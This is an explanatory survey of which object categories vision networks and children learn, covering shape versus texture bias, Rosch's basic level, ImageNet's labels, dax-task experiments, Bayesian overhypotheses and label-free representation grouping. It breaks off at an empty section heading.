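# Which object categories vision models learn, and why: shape, texture and the statistics of training data

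## What are object categories, shape and texture?

An object category is a group of things that people or machines treat as equivalent for some purpose, usually under one name. Sorting images into such categories is among the oldest tasks in computer vision, the field that builds programs to interpret images. Since the early 2010s, the best programs for this task have been neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, called weights, come from training on examples. A network learns to separate dogs from cats without anyone specifying what distinguishes them, so researchers have to work out afterwards which features of the image it uses.

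It is hard to tell whether a network recognizes objects by shape or by texture, because the two appear together in ordinary photographs. A network can identify a dog correctly from either its outline or its fur. The difference shows only when shape and texture don't appear together, or when someone examines how the network groups objects beyond the categories it learned to name. Psychologists asked similar questions about people decades earlier, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

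### Animal, dog, beagle

A beagle is also a dog and an animal. Psychologists call the middle category, dog, the basic level. Animal is the superordinate level and beagle the subordinate level. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, argued that the basic level is more than a habit of speech. They started from the premise that certain features of real objects tend to occur together. For example, a creature with feathers is more likely to have wings than a creature with fur. If features group together like this, some categories match the groups better than others.

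They expressed this through cue validity, which is roughly the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has a certain attribute. Adding up the cue validities of all a category's attributes gives a total for the category. Animal gets a low total because animals have few attributes in common. Beagle also gets a low one, since most of what is true of beagles is true of other dogs and so hardly points to beagles in particular. The total should peak at dog. (Psychologists later developed a related measure, category utility.)

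To find the level of category at which the number of shared attributes rises most, Rosch and colleagues gave 200 students the names of objects and 75 seconds per name to list attributes. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. Furniture had 3 attributes, the basic-level categories chair, table and lamp averaged 9.0, and narrower kinds such as kitchen chair averaged 10.3. Nearly all the increase therefore came between furniture and the basic level. A second experiment asked for the body movements people make when they use an object, and the increase was even more concentrated at the basic level. Clothing had 2 shared movements, trousers, socks and shirts averaged 19.0, and their subtypes averaged 19.2.

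The third experiment, the most relevant here, compared the outlines of objects from sixteen basic-level categories, including dog, cat, fish and butterfly. The researchers brought pictures to a standard size and viewpoint, traced the outlines, laid one over another, and divided the area the two shared by the area they did not. In 15 of the 16 categories, members overlapped more with each other than with other members of the same superordinate category, such as animals. Overlap was higher still within more specific categories, but the increase was much smaller. In a follow-up, the researchers averaged pairs of outlines by drawing a line midway between them. When both outlines came from the same basic-level category, students named it correctly for 25 of 32 averages. When they came from different basic-level categories and neither object was still recognisable, students did no better than chance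 at picking the superordinate category.

Dog is therefore about the broadest category whose members share a distinctive shape. A learner that grouped pictures by outline alone would end up near the basic level without being given any names, which is why research on shape often overlaps with research on category levels. However, the subordinate comparisons covered only six man-made classes, such as chairs and shoes. Extending the result to dogs and beagles is an extrapolation, and dog breeds may well differ in outline more than kitchen tables do. The team also made no comparable measurement of surface pattern, so texture might track the basic level just as well as shape does.

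People also use the basic level first. After hearing a name, students took an average of 535 milliseconds to confirm that it fitted a picture if the name was basic-level, 591 if it was superordinate and 659 if it was subordinate. When asked to name pictures, students gave the basic-level name in 1,595 of 1,618 cases, even when the set contained two kinds of the same object that the basic-level name did not distinguish. A separate check showed that students from the same population mostly knew the other names.

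The basic level is not the same for everyone. Rosch and colleagues had expected sparrow and trout to be basic, but their students treated bird and fish that way. One participant, a former airplane mechanic, listed far more attributes for particular types of airplane than anyone else did. The researchers concluded that the basic level depends on both the structure of the world and what a person knows about it.

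### Texture, local shape and global shape

In a photograph of a beagle standing side-on in front of a brick wall, the short fur and the brickwork are both textures. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, define texture as an image region with "spatially stationary statistics". For example, one part of the wall has about as many light and dark spots or slanted edges as another. A drooping ear, a paw or the curve of the muzzle is local shape, because each fits inside a small window of the image. Global shape is how the parts are arranged within one outline, with the head at one end of the trunk, four legs below and the tail up.

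In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) separate shape from texture by cutting an image into a grid of tiles and shuffling them. A three-by-three grid destroys the overall shape but leaves many parts whole. A six-by-six grid breaks up the parts as well, but textures such as fur and brick survive both shuffles.

Parts can be enough to identify an object. *Learning Object Focused Attention* (2025) gives the example of a rabbit, which the ears alone may identify. A network that labels a rabbit correctly may therefore be using only the ears. A configural property depends on both the parts and their arrangement, so a test of global shape has to change the arrangement while keeping the parts intact.

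The boundary between texture and local shape is less clear. Geirhos and colleagues count many small bottles side by side as a texture, even though each bottle has a shape, because the same statistics recur across the picture. Some of the textures in their experiments were of this kind. Burgert and colleagues object that such images contain contours and pieces of silhouette as well as the surface pattern. The meaning of a reported preference for texture may therefore depend on what the textures looked like.

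The definition of "shape" varies between authors too. Rosch and colleagues measured only the silhouette, while Geirhos and colleagues also include contours inside it, such as the edge of the beagle's ear against its neck.

### From pixels to an answer

An image enters a network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. In a convolutional network (CNN), the first layer holds a set of filters, each a small block of weights. The network slides each filter across the image, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products. A high total means the spot resembles the filter's pattern. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes the steps that follow. The network replaces negative totals with zero and, in many designs, keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, so that exact position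 matters less. The next layer applies new filters to these responses, and each of its results depends on a larger part of the image. The top layers combine the responses into one score per category. Finally, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

*How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018) describes how the first filters typically respond to edges and coloured blobs, and deeper ones to general shapes and parts of objects. Even with these deeper filters, the top layers could reach the final answer just as well by adding up evidence from many separate patches of fur as by using the whole shape.

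A vision transformer (ViT), as described by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, first cuts the image into square patches. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 16-pixel squares gives 196 patches. The network converts each patch into a list of numbers and adds to it, number by number, a second list that marks the patch's position. It also includes one extra list, the class token, that belongs to no patch. In each layer, a step called attention updates every list with a weighted mixture of all the lists, using weights that the network computes from the lists themselves. After the last layer, a small classifier converts the class token into category scores.

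The two designs differ in inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. A CNN's design assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A ViT can combine information from the beagle's ear and tail in its first layer, and before training its position lists don't indicate which patches are neighbours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained on the standard ImageNet set, without strong regularisation, scored a few percentage points below CNNs of similar size. ViTs trained on 14 million to 300 million images matched or beat the CNNs. These results are about accuracy, and two equally accurate networks can still rely on different cues.

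In training with labels, the network assigns a probability to each possible label for a photograph, and the training program computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The program then works out how each weight affects the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next batch of images. The label gives only the category, such as "beagle", and not the features that identify it. The network can therefore lower the loss by using any feature that helps to tell beagles from everything else, including the ears, coat, outline or even the grass in the background.

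Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels. In one common form, the program makes two copies of a photograph, randomly crops and recolours each one, and adjusts the network's weights so that both copies get similar representations (the lists of numbers the network computes for an image) while different photographs get distinct ones. The network has no list of possible answers, so researchers look for its categories by checking which images have similar representations. The choice of alterations affects which cues the network can rely on. For example, random recolouring makes colour less dependable.

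Vision-language models learn from images paired with text. One type trains an image network and a text network together so that a photograph and its own caption have similar representations. To classify a picture, the user compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match. Another type passes the image representation to a language model, which writes the answer. In both types, the categories come from the words people used in the paired text. If caption writers name things as Rosch's students did, those words will mostly be basic-level.

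### ImageNet's thousand labels

ImageNet instead takes its categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into sets, called synsets, and links each set to a broader one, so that a path runs from beagle up through dog to animal. In 2014 the full collection held about 14 million images under 21,841 synsets. Researchers usually use "ImageNet" to mean a subset made for an annual competition, with 1,000 synsets and 1,281,167 training images. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe this subset in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. For the first competition, the organisers drew synsets at random and removed obscure ones by hand. In 2012 they replaced 90 synsets with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and the list has not changed since.

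*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, counts 118 dog breeds on the list, excluding wolves, foxes and wild dogs. Russakovsky and colleagues count 120. They also required that no synset on the list be an ancestor of another, so "dog" cannot be on the list because "beagle" is. A network trained on these labels therefore cannot output "dog", and anyone who wants a basic-level answer has to pool the breeds afterwards.

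Wang and Cottrell (2015), in *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition*, measured how far ImageNet's 1,000 labels are from everyday categories. They asked online workers to judge the level of each label, settled disagreements by hand, and ended up with 308 basic-level categories. The dog category had 147,873 images, roughly one in nine, while hatchet had 891. If outlines differ little below the basic level, telling so many breeds apart depends more on coat, colour and small parts. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021), in *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning*, built an alternative called ecoset, which has 1.5 million images in 565 basic-level categories chosen for their relevance to people.

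The labels also contain more errors than their makers believed. Russakovsky and colleagues found 5 errors in 1,500 test images. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, asked trained annotators to recheck the separate validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the images needed more than one label. Stricter standards probably explain part of the difference in error rates, since the new annotators rewrote class definitions and caught mistakes such as one desert viper labelled as another. These confusions between similar classes matter less in shape and texture tests that use a few broad categories like dog, car and chair.

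### Three explanations for grouping by shape

A trained network might classify an image with the outline of a beagle and the surface of a brick wall as a dog. There are three possible explanations for why it relies on shape. The first is that shape predicted the labels in the training data better than texture did, and the network learned whichever cue predicted best. Labels count as part of the data here because they determine which regularities are useful. The second is that early training gave the network a general preference for shape, which carries over to categories that were not in its training data, much as young children extend a new noun to other things of the same shape. The third is that the network's architecture makes some cues easier to learn than others, whatever the images.

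| Explanation | Change the images, keep the network | Change the network, keep the images |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The preference follows the images. If texture stops predicting the label, shape takes over. | Little changes. |
| Learned preference | Timing matters. A network trained from scratch on the new images acquires a new preference; one that already has a preference keeps it for a while. | Little changes, if both networks learn the same categories in the same order. |
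| Architecture | The preference stays roughly where it was. | The preference shifts. |

Architecture, training data and a learned preference can each be part of the explanation. Retraining a network from scratch on altered images can provide evidence against architecture, but it cannot separate the other two, because the network should change under either one. To separate them, a researcher has to show the trained network one example each of unfamiliar objects, in images where shape and texture are equally informative. If the network has learned a preference for shape, it should still group the objects by shape. If it has only learned cues for particular categories, there is no reason to expect it to favor shape or texture consistently.

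The effect of a network's design is hard to isolate because designs tend to come with their own training recipes. Burgert and colleagues took all but one of their networks pretrained from a public library, so differences between their CNNs and ViTs may come from augmentation or length of training as easily as from the design.

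## Why do people group objects by shape, and can a network learn to?

The idea of testing learners on unfamiliar objects comes from developmental psychology. Researchers built such a test for children in the 1980s, and several groups have since run versions of it on networks.

### The dax task

Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones published the test in 1988. Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes a session in which an experimenter showed a three-year-old a small toy and said, "This is a dax." The toy was wooden, blue, U-shaped and about two inches square. Seven other toys differed from it in size, material (cloth or sponge) or shape. The experimenter held them up one by one and asked "is this a dax?", or held up two and asked which was the dax. Children extended the word to toys that were roughly U-shaped and largely ignored size and material.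 Adults did the same in later experiments. Psychologists call this tendency the shape bias.

The shape bias appears at around age two and grows stronger with time, as Portelance, Frank and colleagues (2021) note in their review of the research in *The Emergence of the Shape Bias Results from Communicative Efficiency*. It is strongest for man-made objects and often disappears for things like foods and substances. For man-made objects, shape can even outweigh use. Maugh (1998), in *Objects' Shape, Not Function, Found to Be Key in Early Language Development*, reports an experiment by Landau's team in which children were more likely to use the word "comb" for a comb-shaped piece of writing paper than for a toy rake or a plastic fork, although the rake or fork could have worked as a comb.

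Seeing more examples can weaken the shape bias. In experiments reported in *Relation between dimensional distinctiveness and comparison format in a novel noun generalization* (2025), most preschoolers chose the shape match after seeing one named object. When the experimenters showed them two examples of the same category, children also chose texture matches, especially if the textures were distinctive.

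### Do names teach children to look at shape?

One explanation is that learning early words trains children to attend to shape. Larissa Samuelson and Linda Smith reported in 1999 that the first 300 nouns children learn mostly name man-made objects, in categories that adults judge to be well organised by shape. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) proposed that children generalise from such nouns in two stages. After learning names for particular balls and cups, a child makes a first-order generalisation, that balls are round and cups are cup-shaped, and can then recognise a new cup. After learning several such categories, the child can make a second-order generalisation, that things with the same name usually have the same shape. The child can then infer much of a new noun's meaning from one example, so vocabulary should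 grow faster.

To test the idea, Smith and colleagues taught an artificial vocabulary to eight 17-month-olds, who were too young to show the bias. Once a week for seven weeks, each child played with toys named wifs, zups, daxes and lugs. Each name covered two toys with the same shape but different colours, textures and sizes. In week eight, the experimenter held up a familiar zup and asked for another one from three new objects, one matching the zup in shape, one in colour and one in texture. The children chose the shape match 88% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. In week nine the names and all the objects were new, and the children still chose the shape match 70% of the time. Eight children without training chose it 36% of the time in week eight and 34% in week nine.

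The training also seemed to affect what children learned at home. Over eight weeks, the trained children gained an average of 41.4 object names on a standard checklist that parents filled in, while the untrained children gained 13.8. The groups did not differ in other kinds of words. The groups were small, and parents who watched the weekly naming sessions might have started naming more things themselves.

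A second experiment, with 24 children, addressed part of that worry. One group repeated the original training. Another heard just as many names, but for categories organised by colour or texture. The third played with the original pairs of same-shaped toys and heard remarks such as "here is one, here is another" instead of names. All three groups learned the property their own toys shared. Only the first group generalised new names for new objects by shape, choosing the shape match 65% of the time, against 34% in the colour-and-texture group and 32% in the group without names. The extra vocabulary growth also appeared only in the first group.

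Paul Bloom and Gil Diesendruck have defended another explanation, in which words have no special role. Children take a noun to name a kind of thing, and they use shape because it is usually good evidence of kind. A hammer's shape, for instance, lets people use it as a hammer. If this is right, children should rely less on shape where it is a poor guide to kind, and they do. But a child who only kept separate statistics for tools and for foods would behave the same way, so this behavior is weak evidence for their explanation.

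The group without names is a better test. If shape matters because it indicates what kind of thing an object is, those children should have learned the general lesson too, but they did not. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) suggests that the children may not have realised the two matching toys belonged together, in which case they learned only that these particular toys had striking shapes. An experimenter could make the grouping clear without naming anything by telling the child that both toys are "the same kind of thing". The dispute is still open. *How children generalize novel nouns*, a 2024 eye-tracking study, observes that most researchers accept the shape bias but explain it in different ways.

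### Infants who know about seven words

Evidence from younger children helps separate perceiving shape from using it to extend a name to new objects. For *Perception of an object's global shape is best described by a model*, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2022) tested 82 infants aged 6 to 12 months. Infants that age understand about seven words, and about ten common objects dominate what they see.

The researchers studied an object's shape skeleton, a set of axes running through the middle of its parts, like a stick figure. Each infant watched a video of one unfamiliar rotating object until their interest faded, then saw two new objects. One had the same skeleton as the original but differently shaped parts, and the other had a different skeleton as well. Infants tend to look longer at what seems new to them, and 25 of the 34 infants in the first experiment looked longer at the object with the different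 skeleton. In the second experiment, every object had two parts on either side of a third, so the objects did not differ in their rough layout. Still, 33 of the 48 infants looked longer at the object with the different skeleton. Looking times on the first test trial also showed that infants could tell the same-skeleton object from the original, so they were treating the two as similar despite noticing the difference.

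Children therefore don't need a stock of nouns to perceive global shape. That rules out the strongest form of the attention account, in which learning names creates the perception of shape, a possibility Smith and colleagues had left open. Their main claim still stands, because untrained children of 17 to 19 months chose at random when they had to extend a name. The infant results fit Bloom's view somewhat better, since they show grouping by shape with hardly any language. However, no infant had to choose between shape and colour or texture, and a longer look doesn't show whether the infant took two objects to be the same kind of thing. The two sets of results don't establish either account, so the safest conclusion is that infants can compare objects by global shape well before they use shape to decide what a name applies to.

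### Overhypotheses

Kemp and colleagues worked out how a learner could get from a few named objects to a general rule about names. In an example they borrowed from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white. One black marble from a new bag is then enough to suggest that the whole bag is black. The expectation that every bag is uniform in colour is an overhypothesis, meaning a general belief that limits which specific guesses a learner considers. The shape bias is an overhypothesis about names, the expectation that objects with the same name have the same shape.

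The table below has the same structure as the toddlers' training, with invented shapes and colours.

| Name | Shapes of the two examples | Colours of the two examples |
|---|---|---|
| wif | arch, arch | red, green |
| zup | ring, ring | blue, yellow |
| dax | cross, cross | black, orange |
| lug | wedge, wedge | white, brown |
| teema (new, one example) | hook, ? | purple, ? |

In the model, each category has its own proportions for each feature, such as the share of wifs that are red. Across all categories, β is how common each value of a feature is, and α is how mixed a typical category is. When α is close to zero, nearly all members of a category have the same value, and when α is large, each category resembles the overall mix. A category's proportions come from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters αβ, and its members are random draws from those proportions.

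Suppose there are ten possible shapes and ten possible colours, all equally common. The probability that two members of a category match is then (1 + α/10) / (1 + α). For simplicity, consider only two values of α: 0.1 for uniform categories and 10 for mixed ones. The probability of a match is about 0.92 for uniform categories and 0.18 for mixed ones. All four complete pairs in the table match in shape, which has a probability of 0.92⁴, or about 0.71, if categories are uniform, and about 0.001 if they are mixed. The evidence therefore favours uniform shape by roughly 650 to 1. None of the pairs match in colour, which favours mixed colour by 10,000 to 1. A learner who initially considered the two values of α equally likely should now give a probability of about 0.92 that a second teema will be hook-shaped, and only about 0.18 that it will be purple.

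The full model weighs all values of α and β instead of two. Given data like the toddlers', it preferred the shape match for both familiar and new names, slightly more strongly for familiar ones, as the children did. It can also learn different rules for different kinds of things. After two examples from each of two solid-object categories and two substance categories, it extended the names of new solids by shape and those of new substances by material.

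The model also predicts that, with 64 marbles to show, the best way to teach someone that bags are uniform is to draw two from each of 32 bags. Drawing 32 from each of two bags shows a lot about those two bags but little about bags in general. Drawing one from each of 64 bags shows nothing about uniformity, because no two marbles come from the same bag.

This last case may explain an odd result with a border collie named Gable, who knew names for 54 objects. When Emile van der Zee's team gave Gable a version of the dax task, the dog extended the new word by size, according to Scientific American. *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)* reports that after 39 days with the toy, Gable chose the texture match in 8 of 10 trials. If each of Gable's words named a single toy, the vocabulary held no evidence about what members of a category share. But the fact that dogs handle objects with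 their mouths could also explain the result, and results from one dog can't show which explanation is right.

Kemp and colleagues' model had a major advantage because its input already listed each object's shape, colour and texture separately. A network that receives pixels has to learn what counts as a shape.

### ImageNet networks and unfamiliar objects

In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) gave a version of the dax task to Inception, a CNN trained on ImageNet. Each trial used photographs of three objects: a probe, an object with the same shape in another colour, and an object with the same colour but another shape. In one trial the probe was a silver tuning fork, and the choices were a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo. The researchers took the network's choice to be the object whose representation was closer to the probe's.

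On 50 trials with objects from Linda Smith's laboratory, the network chose the shape match 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On 30 trials with pictures from the web, it did so 97% of the time. The team had picked web objects that were unlikely to appear in ImageNet, so the result suggests that the network's preference for shape extends beyond the categories it was trained on. The trials tested shape against colour only, so the result is compatible with the finding by Geirhos and colleagues that ImageNet-trained CNNs favour texture over shape.

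The researchers then trained 15 copies of Inception that differed only in their random starting weights. On the laboratory objects, the copies chose by shape an average of 45% of the time at the start of training and 63% at the end, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. They reached almost identical accuracy on ImageNet, and accuracy did not predict how strongly a copy favoured shape. The preference also rose and fell considerably within a single training run. Training on ImageNet moved every copy towards shape, but by different amounts, so one network's score should not be taken to represent all networks of the same design.

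Ritter and colleagues credited both the data and the architecture. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), Hill, Clark and colleagues put more weight on the data. They trained an agent with a convolutional vision network to walk around a simulated room and bump into whichever of two objects matched a word. During training, "dax" always meant a black pencil. When tested on "dax", the agent had to choose between a pencil in a new colour and a black object with a new shape.

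An agent that had learned eight colour words and no shape words grouped objects by colour. An agent that had learned eight of each did the same, perhaps because pixel values encode colour directly but not shape. An agent that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words showed a clear shape bias. The same architecture therefore produced opposite preferences depending on its vocabulary, although the result with equal numbers of words shows that it started with a bias towards colour. The 20-word agent had more shape words than the balanced agent and also had no colour words, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered more.

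### Eight categories, six examples each

Smith's toddlers learned a shape bias from only four categories, a far smaller set than ImageNet. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) asked how little training data a network needs to do the same. They trained small networks on categories in which shape determined the name while colour and texture varied at random. They then tested whether the networks matched new objects by shape, colour or texture. They counted 70% shape choices as a substantial bias, which is about the level the trained toddlers had reached.

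Their simplest network received each object as 60 binary digits, 20 each for shape, colour and texture. Before training it chose almost evenly among the three. Three examples of each of four categories raised its shape choices to 80%. A small CNN that received images of coloured polygons needed more:

| Network | Categories | Examples per category | Shape choices on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
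| Binary patterns | 2 | 6 | 71% |
| Binary patterns | 4 | 3 | 80% |
| CNN on images | 4 | 12 | 70% |
| CNN on images | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| CNN on images | 32 | 3 | 74% |

The binary-pattern results agree with Kemp's prediction that a fixed number of examples teaches the general rule better when spread over more categories. The CNN did better with 48 images spread over eight categories than over four. But it did no better with 96 images spread over 32 categories than with the 48 images in eight, probably because it also had to learn to recognise shapes from pixels, which takes several views of the same shape. Both networks needed less data to generalise familiar names than new ones, which matches the order Smith and colleagues had proposed.

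Colour was much easier to learn than shape. When Feinman and Lake named the objects by colour instead, the CNN chose the colour match 73% of the time after training on three examples of each of two categories. A network can identify a colour from a single pixel, but it must combine information across the image to identify a shape.

They also trained 20 CNNs on a mixture of shape, colour and texture names in roughly the proportions of early English vocabulary. Networks with a larger increase in shape choices also learned more object names. The correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.81 in an earlier study of eight children. This fits the idea that the shape bias speeds up word learning, but both measures could also rise simply because training is going well.

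These networks learned to prefer shape from very little data, and the preference carried over to new categories. The experiment doesn't show whether networks would learn it from ordinary photographs. An untrained network already favoured shape when Feinman and Lake drew the texture onto the object in the ordinary colour channels, so they put texture in a separate fourth channel. The starting preference thus depended on how they encoded the image. Every member of a category also had exactly the same outline, with a random texture and a plain white background. Real dogs vary in outline, and their fur helps to identify them.

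*Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) suggests a related way to instil a shape bias. The paper trains a network on artificial concepts sampled to favour simple rules, and proposes for future work that shape-based concepts be sampled more often.

### Why would nouns follow shape in the first place?

If children learn the shape bias from nouns, we still need to explain why so many nouns group objects by shape. Portelance and colleagues proposed that people need to distinguish shapes when they communicate, and simulated this with pairs of networks. One network, the speaker, received an image of an object and sent a message of up to seven symbols. The other, the listener, used the message to pick out the same object, shown from a different viewpoint, among four images. The symbols had no meaning at the start, so the pair had to develop a vocabulary. The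 objects came in ten shapes, eight colours, two materials and two sizes.

When the researchers chose the objects at random, the pairs developed messages that distinguished colours better than shapes. As the researchers increased the share of games in which the four objects differed only in shape, the messages carried more information about shape and less about colour. When such games made up 40% of the total, the pairs had a strong shape bias.

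Next, the researchers passed the language down through 14 generations, with new networks learning from old ones. The shape bias lasted if 40% of the games each generation played were shape games. If later generations played only random games, the bias faded and performance on colour began to recover, even though these networks had inherited a shape-based language.

A further test separated the contents of the images from the demands of the task. Using fewer colours made the networks better at distinguishing shapes, but the advantage vanished when the researchers made 10% of games depend on colour. The networks' ability to distinguish shapes depended on how often they needed shape to succeed. If the same holds for ImageNet, the labels would matter at least as much as the pictures.

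The simulation has two limits as an account of children. First, the researchers set the share of shape games, so they assumed the need to distinguish objects by shape, and the theory still requires evidence of that need in real conversation. They suggest that it likely comes from the link between an object's shape and its use. Second, all 320 types of object appeared in both training and testing, so the experiment measured what a vocabulary distinguishes and did not test whether the networks could extend a new word to an unfamiliar object.

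Perception also influences language. In *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021), networks whose vision already favoured colour, size or shape developed messages that largely described the property they favoured. The speaker's preference had more effect than the listener's.

### When members of a category differ in shape

The infants in Ayzenberg and Lourenco's study faced a harder problem than most of these networks, because the objects they grouped together had differently shaped parts. The researchers gave the same videos to four object-recognition networks, including one trained on ImageNet, one trained on ImageNet pictures altered to encourage reliance on shape over texture, and one trained on video from infants' head cameras. To imitate the infants' task, the researchers trained a small additional network to reproduce each model's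 response to the first object, then used its error on the new objects as a stand-in for looking time.

In the first experiment, all four networks grouped the objects by skeleton more often than chance, but the infants did significantly better than any of them. A program that computed the shape skeleton directly came closest to the infants and did not differ significantly from them. Neither did a model of visual motion, so the rotation in the videos may have helped. The network trained on altered pictures had learned to favour shape over texture, but it still fell short of infants who knew about seven words.

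## What groupings do vision models form, with and without labels?

In the dax task, an experimenter chooses the objects, and the result shows only which of two candidates has a representation closer to the probe's. To find out which groups a network forms across hundreds of categories, researchers compare the representations of many images at once.

### Reading groups from distances

The numbers in an image's representation can be treated as coordinates, so each image is a point in a space. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which multiplies two representations entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by both magnitudes. It is 1 for representations that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones.

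A nearest-neighbour vote is the simplest test of whether a vision model groups images by category. For each new image, researchers find the labelled images with the most similar representations and assign the most common label among them. If the vote is usually right, the model places images of the same category close together, even if it was trained without labels.

Clustering instead builds groups from the distances between representations. *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (2026) averages the representations of each category, joins the two most similar averages under a parent, and repeats until one tree remains. In one example, bird and deer ended up under the same parent. The procedure produces a tree from any set of points, so a tree alone doesn't show that the network represents a hierarchy.

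Comparing these groups with people's requires data on what people find similar. Much of it comes from an odd-one-out task using THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. A participant sees three objects and picks the one that fits least, which is taken to mean that the other two are alike. The public collection contains 4.7 million such choices. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) applies the same task to networks by treating the two images with the most similar representations as the pair and the third as the odd one out. Random guessing would match the human choice a third of the time.

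Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares all the distances together. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, describe the steps. Researchers first make a table of the dissimilarity between every two objects, one for people and one for the network. Both tables are symmetric, so only the entries above the diagonal matter, which for 1,854 objects means about 1.7 million numbers. The researchers write these entries as two long lists, d for people and e for the network, and compute the correlation:

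r = Σ(dₖ − d̄)(eₖ − ē) / √[Σ(dₖ − d̄)² · Σ(eₖ − ē)²]

Here k indexes the pairs of objects, and d̄ and ē are the averages of the two lists. The table below gives an example with four objects and invented distances.

| Pair | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| dog, bird | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| car, boat | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| dog, car | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| dog, boat | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| bird, car | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| bird, boat | 0.9 | 1.0 |

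The correlation is 0.94, although the network's distances separate only animals from vehicles. Swapping dog and bird in its column would change nothing. A high RSA score can therefore come entirely from broad groups.

To get around this, Takahashi and colleagues removed the object names and had a program pair up the objects using only the distances, choosing the pairing that made the two tables agree best. In the example, the program would match animals with animals, but it would match the dog with the dog only by chance.

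### Groups that form without labels

Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, asked whether categories appear when a network learns only to tell individual photographs apart. They made five altered views of each ImageNet photograph by cropping, rescaling and recolouring it. A CNN turned each view into 128 numbers. Training pulled the numbers for the five views towards their average and pushed them away from those for the 4,096 images the network had seen most recently.

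After a network was trained without labels, with each photograph treated as its own class, a nearest-neighbour vote picked the right one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels 37.3% of the time. The same architecture scored 58.8% after training with labels and 3.5% with no training. Training without labels had therefore brought photographs of the same category closer together. The network also predicted activity patterns in people's visual cortex about as well as the version trained with labels. However, for a set of 72 everyday objects, both versions left more than half of the explainable variation in the later visual areas unexplained, so their similar scores don't mean that either one grouped objects as people do.

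Later label-free networks group ImageNet photographs much better. Many belong to the DINO family, in which a ViT learns to give matching outputs for different crops of one photograph. Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) trained such networks on ImageNet in *Two Global Crops Suffice*, and their best recipe at the standard size reached 80.4% in the nearest-neighbour vote. Both the network and the training method differ from those of Konkle and Alvarez, so the improvement can't be attributed to either one alone.

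Sunagad and colleagues also changed the training task but kept the same architecture and photographs. Besides the vote, they measured whether the network matched corresponding parts of different objects, such as the ears of two dogs.

| Training task | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Parts matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Match two large crops of one photograph | 72.4% | 31.2% |
| Match one large crop with eight small ones | 47.0% | 10.6% |
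| Match crops from two photographs of the same category | 31.0% | 7.3% |
| Match recoloured or otherwise altered copies of one crop | 22.4% | 20.1% |
| Predict the content of hidden patches only | 1.8% | 6.8% |

The third row is surprising because the researchers used ImageNet's labels to choose the pairs, so the network received more information about categories and still grouped the images worse. It grouped them better when it matched two different but overlapping views of the same object. The photographs and the architecture alone don't determine the groups, though the experiment covers only DINO-style training on ImageNet.

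The groups that vision models form without labels resemble human ones mainly at the level of broad categories. In *Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks*, Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025) trained a small CNN without labels on tiny photographs and tested it on categories it had not seen. They averaged the representations of ten examples per category, then assigned each new picture to the nearer of two averages. They treated categories that the network often confused as close and grouped them into clusters. These clusters matched human groupings, such as large carnivores, well enough that the researchers proposed label-free learning as a model of infants before language.

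Takahashi and colleagues looked for finer agreement by matching objects without using their names. For networks trained on images alone, the method matched individual objects no better than chance, but it put them in the right broad category more often than chance. For CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, it correctly matched about 20% of objects, compared with about 0.05% expected by chance. Language therefore seems to matter most for distinctions within a broad category. However, CLIP was also trained on different images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of captions.

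Some of the groups reflect how images look more than what objects they show. In *Deep Taxonomic Networks for Unsupervised Hierarchical Prototype Discovery*, Wang, Haarer and colleagues (2025) built a network that arranges unlabelled images in a tree. One branch separated deer-like animals from horses with riders. Another put red fire trucks with police cars, and a cluster of dark silhouettes included both ostriches and cars. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) examined pairs of images on which CLIP and DINO disagreed sharply. CLIP tended to group images by object type or by writing in the picture, and DINO by colour scheme. Those pairs were extreme cases, but they suggest that label-free training groups things by appearance, which often but not always matches what they are.

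### Splitting a representation into features

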